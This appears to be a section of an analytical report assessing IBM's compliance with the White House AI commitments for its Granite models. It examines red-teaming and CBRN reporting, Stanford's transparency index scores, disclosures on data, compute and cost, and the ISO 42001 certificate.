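Across all eight commitments, IBM met 16 of the 30 indicators, or 53%, which was also the average. It ranked seventh of the 16 companies and first among the eight that signed in September 2023. IBM received four of its 16 points automatically, because those indicators concern watermarks for audio and images, and its flagship models don't generate either. Without those four indicators, IBM would have 12 points out of 26, or 46%.

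The 86% score is a fair but slightly generous summary of what IBM published about Granite 3.0, because a thin disclosure earns the same point as a thorough one on a yes-or-no indicator. The score doesn't apply to Granite 4.1 or 4.2, for which IBM published less about safety.

### Zero for red-teaming, but a point for reporting it

IBM scored zero out of three for the first commitment, on conducting red-teaming, but received the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing. Both scores are possible because the indicators have different requirements.

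To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company had to show that its tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that IBM recruited employees as volunteer red-teamers, but they found no evidence that the volunteers covered those areas. For external red-teaming, a company had to describe what the outside testers did, and IBM had disclosed a partnership but few details about it. The remaining point required tests on every risk listed in the commitment, including self-replication, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it.

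So the zero means that IBM hadn't shown that its red-teaming was broad or organized enough, not that it did none. IBM named its two outside testers to Stanford only in 2025, after the study's cutoff. Naming them earlier might have helped with the external point, but IBM still said little about what they did.

The reporting indicator requires only that a company publish the results of adversarial tests used to decide whether to deploy a model. Wang and colleagues gave IBM the point, saying the Granite 3.0 paper "details red-teaming results". This seems generous, because IBM mentions its internal red-teaming in the paper's section on social harms but gives no findings there. It does publish detailed benchmark scores, including scores on AttaQ.

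Giving IBM the point is defensible if a fixed set of adversarial questions counts as adversarial testing, and AttaQ's role in IBM's release decisions supports counting it. But Amazon, Google and Meta lost the point for describing their red-teaming without giving results, and it is fair to say IBM did the same with its human testers' work.

### The missing CBRN results

IBM didn't earn the one reporting point because the Granite 3.0 paper has no CBRN results. Wang and colleagues required safety evaluations that "target severe safety risks such as CBRN and child safety", so tests of toxicity and bias alone didn't count. Microsoft didn't earn the point either, because its published safety results for Phi-4, another fairly small model, included none on CBRN. Only five companies earned it.

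There is a good case that IBM should have received it, because the pledge covers only tests that a company ran, and the September text makes the list of red-teaming topics depend on each model's capabilities and use.

Granite 3.0 8B was also probably too weak to give much help to someone building a weapon. It scored 33.81 on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, on which guessing would give about 25. Testing the model for this risk would have taken time that IBM could have spent on more likely harms, such as leaks of customers' personal information.

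If so, IBM should have explained this in the paper. A sentence such as "we did not test for CBRN risks because the model has too little scientific knowledge to increase them" would have taken almost no effort and revealed nothing dangerous. Without it, readers can't tell whether IBM considered the risk at all. The explanation matters more for open models, because IBM can't withdraw the weights if its judgment turns out to be wrong. Meta also publishes its models' weights, and it earned the point by reporting on CBRN risks, cybersecurity and child safety for Llama 3.3.

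The reply seems stronger overall, though it supports a slightly different criticism. IBM probably didn't break the pledge by publishing no CBRN results for Granite 3.0, but its report was incomplete because it gave no reason for leaving them out.

The case for skipping the CBRN test has also weakened since then. Granite 4.2 30B scored 66.41 on GPQA, and even the 8B model scored 64.14. Part of the gain may come from differences in how IBM ran GPQA, which also doesn't measure the ability to make weapons. Still, IBM can no longer argue that its models barely beat guessing on graduate-level science. The Granite 4.2 card doesn't include a CBRN result or explain why it is missing.

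## What Stanford's transparency scores show about IBM

IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the highest score any company has received. But only about 15 of those points are for information IBM promised to report in the White House pledge. It earned the rest by answering other questions, such as those about its training data, computing power and costs. The score is therefore better evidence that IBM is unusually open in general than that it kept the pledge.

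### How the index works

The index is a list of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use it to score companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. The indicators cover what went into a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release.

The latest scores come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). (They are a different group from Wang and colleagues, who graded the White House commitments.) The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven, including IBM, agreed to write reports answering all 100 questions. The researchers wrote reports for six others using public information.

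Two researchers then scored each answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. They sent each company its provisional scores and let it clarify or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Part of the index | Indicators | IBM's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 34 | 9.2 |
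| The model and its release | 30 | 28 | 13.8 |
| Use, monitoring and policies | 36 | 33 | 17.8 |

### From 64 to 95

| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Not scored |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 64 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | 95 |

IBM was not among the ten companies in the index's first edition, published on October 18, 2023, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). IBM had signed the pledge five weeks earlier, so it has no pre-pledge score to compare with later ones.

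In 2025 IBM finished 23 points ahead of the next company, Writer, which also sells AI to businesses. There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still uses the 2025 results.

IBM's rise of 31 points is hard to interpret because the questions changed. Nine of the 100 stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and 55 were completely new. In 2024 IBM lost points on three questions because it did not make clear which of its training data was copyrighted, licensed or personal. None of the three is in the 2025 edition.

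Some of the improvement was real, though. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), IBM lost a point because the weights of its 13-billion-parameter Granite model were not open. IBM has since released open weights. The researchers also made several questions stricter in 2025, and of the nine companies they scored in both years, only IBM and Writer improved.

The average fell partly because the 2025 edition included new companies with low scores and fewer companies took part willingly. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

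### What IBM disclosed about its data

IBM earned all 20 points for training data, while most companies earned few. In its answers to Stanford CRFM, it named:

- its five largest public sources: the web collections FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, IBM's own web crawls, and two sets of computer code
- its four suppliers of licensed data: OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale
- its web crawler, IBMCrawlerBot, which checks each site's robots.txt file, where owners state what crawlers may visit
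- the models that generated its synthetic data, including two from Mistral and one from Microsoft

IBM was the only company in the index to name its licensed suppliers. It also said that it pays three of them a licence fee and that its contract with Webhose forbids it to disclose the terms.

IBM estimated that 80% of its non-code documents were in English. French, the next largest language, made up 2.3%, and Arabic only 0.19%. These shares describe the data before IBM chose how much of each source to use, but they would still help a company considering Granite for Arabic more than the model card's vague warning does.

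IBM pointed to nine pages of its Granite 3.0 paper for a fuller list of datasets, with links to the public ones. Some datasets that IBM curated itself are not public, so an outsider couldn't rebuild the whole training set. IBM still earned the point for describing its data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, because the rules require nothing for data a company developed internally.

Hardly anyone outside IBM can inspect the data either. The only two organizations IBM named as having direct access are Red Hat, which it owns, and Schellman, which audited it. IBM said it doesn't release the data because of licensing restrictions. It has, however, published the recipe for GneissWeb, its filtered collection of web text, so that others can recreate the collection.

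### Computing power, energy and cost

IBM reported that training Granite 3.0 8B took 5.66 × 10²³ calculations. This is plausible, because a common rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token of training data gives about 5.8 × 10²³ for 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens.

IBM's environmental figures all start from the 832,102 hours of chip time it reported for the same training run:

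1. It multiplied the hours by 700 watts per chip, then by 1.3 to cover cooling and other overhead, which gives about 757 megawatt-hours of electricity.
2. It multiplied the electricity by the average US carbon intensity, 0.39 kg per kilowatt-hour, to get 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide.
3. It multiplied the electricity by its data center's water use, 2.83 liters per kilowatt-hour, to get 2.1 million liters.

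However, the chip time doesn't fit IBM's other answers. IBM said it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, which would be 2.2 million hours of chip time if the chips ran continuously. At that rate, 832,102 hours is only about 45 days of training. The training may have paused, or IBM may have used some of the chips for other work. If neither happened, the energy figure is less than half what it should be.

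IBM put the cost of the model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the final pre-training run, and later training. It based this on chip time at $2.25 an hour, so the total seems to leave out salaries and data licences. Only IBM and Writer disclosed a cost.

Stanford's researchers award points for disclosure, so a point doesn't guarantee that an answer is right or even meaningful. In 2024 they gave IBM the point for total computing power for the answer "240TFLOPs", which appears to be the sum of two chip speeds. Read as a total, it is the amount of computation a single chip does in a second or two.

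### How many points concern the pledge

The table below sorts the 100 indicators by whether they match something in the reporting pledge. Some are borderline, so the totals are approximate.

| Topic | In the pledge? | Indicators | IBM's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and how IBM tested them | Yes | 4 | 3 |
| Risks, safety tests, outside testers and release threshold | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Safety training and its effects | Yes | 4 | 3 |
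| Appropriate and inappropriate uses | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| **Total in the pledge** | | **17** | **15** |
| Training data | No | 20 | 20 |
| Computing power and energy | No | 9 | 9 |
| Training methods, staff and cost | No | 5 | 5 |
| Model design and access | No | 8 | 8 |
| Release, security and distribution | No | 8 | 8 |
| Usage and impact | No | 12 | 10 |
| Monitoring after release | No | 7 | 7 |
| Default behavior, safeguards, enforcement and accountability | No | 14 | 13 |
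| **Total beyond the pledge** | | **83** | **80** |

This count includes indicators on matters the pledge doesn't mention, such as code for rerunning tests and overlap between training data and test questions. A stricter count would leave 10 indicators, and IBM earned all of them.

Either way, IBM could have scored zero on everything in the pledge and still come first, with 80 points to Writer's 72.

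Even the indicators that match the pledge can be easier to satisfy than the pledge itself. IBM earned two points for naming its outside testers and describing its arrangements with them, although it hasn't published the results it pledged to report.

The 2025 index also has no separate indicator for limitations, because Wan and colleagues merged that topic into risks. IBM earned the point for listing risks by naming the seven AttaQ categories, none of which concerns ordinary weaknesses like poor factual recall. Its brief passages on limitations therefore did not lower its score.

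### Points for stating an absence

A company can often earn a point by stating that it doesn't do something or doesn't have the information. IBM earned at least 12 points this way:

| What IBM stated | Points |
|---|---|
| It does not train Granite on customers' prompts | 2 |
| It acquired no new human-made data | 3 |
| It has no data on outside use of Granite | 3 |
| It has no figures on Granite's use in other companies' products | 1 |
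| It has no monthly user figures for its own products that use Granite | 1 |
| It does not coordinate tests with governments after release | 1 |
| It has no way of detecting text that Granite wrote | 1 |

Some of these statements are useful. A bank would want to know that IBM doesn't train on the bank's prompts, and readers learn that no government body works with IBM to test released Granite models. But IBM earned five points for saying it lacked usage figures, and readers still don't know how much people use Granite or for what.

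IBM's answers on usage are also hard to reconcile. It said it had no access to usage data from any distribution channel, including watsonx. But in the same filing it ranked watsonx first by tokens consumed and said most watsonx usage was in the US. Perhaps IBM sees rough totals but not the details.

A similar question arises about the human-made data. IBM Research's post on responsible AI describes collecting extra safety data with a company called DataForce and using examples written by people at another company, Defined.ai. This may not contradict the filing, since IBM used some of that data for add-ons to Granite and may have collected the rest later. But IBM doesn't explain the difference, and three points depended on the answer.

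### The five points IBM lost

IBM lost points for not disclosing:

- how far its training data overlapped with test questions
- code and prompts for checking what its safety training achieved
- how usage varies by country
- which businesses use Granite most
- how often it enforces its usage rules

No company earned either of the first two, and they are the only losses that bear on the pledge.

The scoring of the others was sometimes odd. When asked about its largest business users, IBM repeated that it had no usage data, an answer that had already earned it three points. This time the researchers reasonably refused to give it a point, because IBM could have ranked its customers by revenue. IBM also missed the point for enforcement, where it said it does not publish statistics, though under the rules a company that said it never enforced its policy would have earned it.

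### One entry, several models

Stanford CRFM (2025) labels IBM's entry "Granite 3.3", but IBM's answers mix several versions. For example, the figures for computing power, energy and safety are for Granite 3.0.

This matters less for the energy figure than for the safety scores. IBM told Stanford that a minor version number can mean new fine-tuning or a repeat of the later part of pre-training, so Granite 3.3 may share much of its original training with 3.0. If so, the energy figure is a reasonable minimum for 3.3. Safety scores don't carry over in the same way, yet IBM earned the point for safety results without identifying any safety score as Granite 3.3's.

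### Where users would find this information

The pledge doesn't specify where IBM must publish its reports, so a public filing on Stanford's website could count. But someone who downloads Granite from Hugging Face has little reason to look there, and the filing is out of date because IBM has released Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 since it wrote most of the answers.

This was less of a problem in 2024. IBM took nearly all its answers from its own documents, mainly the paper on its first Granite models. Stanford marked only three as new disclosures, compared with about 17 for the average company. IBM's score of 64 was therefore a fairly direct measure of what its users could already read.

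Some of the 2025 answers also appear in other IBM documents. The dataset list is in the Granite 3.0 paper, the usage rules are in the watsonx terms, and each model's default instructions are in files on Hugging Face. Other answers, such as the cost breakdown and the organization chart, may appear only in the filing. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports often disclosed facts that outsiders could not have found.

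IBM has since released details of the Granite 4.0 models and their datasets as JSON, a structured format that software can read, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. Companies could use these files to check automatically whether a model meets their internal rules, instead of having someone read a model card.

IBM calls the files a first step toward a full "bill of materials", which would also cover code, hardware, data processing and governance. The format makes information easier to use, but it doesn't make up for test results that IBM hasn't published. It's also unclear whether IBM has kept publishing these files consistently, since the dataset files for Granite 4.2 weren't ready at launch.

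### IBM's reading of the score

IBM Research presents the score of 95 as evidence that Granite is "a leader in responsible AI". It says few of Granite's creators were surprised, because openness had been part of their pitch to customers from the start.

IBM deserves a good deal of credit for disclosing six things that no other company did and for being the only one to publish a safety evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. But the index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by disclosing that it does something badly or not at all. IBM, for example, earned a point for disclosing that it has no way to detect Granite's output.

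Wan and colleagues are more cautious about what the scores mean. They found that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't. In 2025, the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each question, and noted that almost every IBM answer "mirrors the formatting" of the sample.

Companies that wrote their own reports were probably more open to begin with, though, so it would be wrong to attribute IBM's lead to skill at filling in forms. Wan and colleagues compared companies on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or a change log. Those that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the rest. The facts in a company's answer are also just as useful if it copied the format of a sample answer.

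### What the ISO certificate covers

IBM often cites the Stanford score alongside its ISO 42001 certificate. Gauthier and Leist write in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the certificate applies to the management system for Granite's language models. Schellman examined IBM's governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards in under three months and found nothing that failed to meet the standard.

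The audit is useful evidence because Schellman, unlike Stanford's researchers, had direct access to Granite's training data. But it covered IBM's processes, so the certificate doesn't set a minimum safety score for Granite or show what IBM's red-teamers found. The certificate can't replace the test results IBM promised to publish.

Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, go further, writing that it gives organizations a trusted foundation for using Granite in "high-stakes contexts", including finance and healthcare. But IBM says in the watsonx terms that it did not intend the service for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Many uses in a bank or hospital fall outside that category, so both statements can be true, but a buyer who saw only the announcement could easily miss the restriction.
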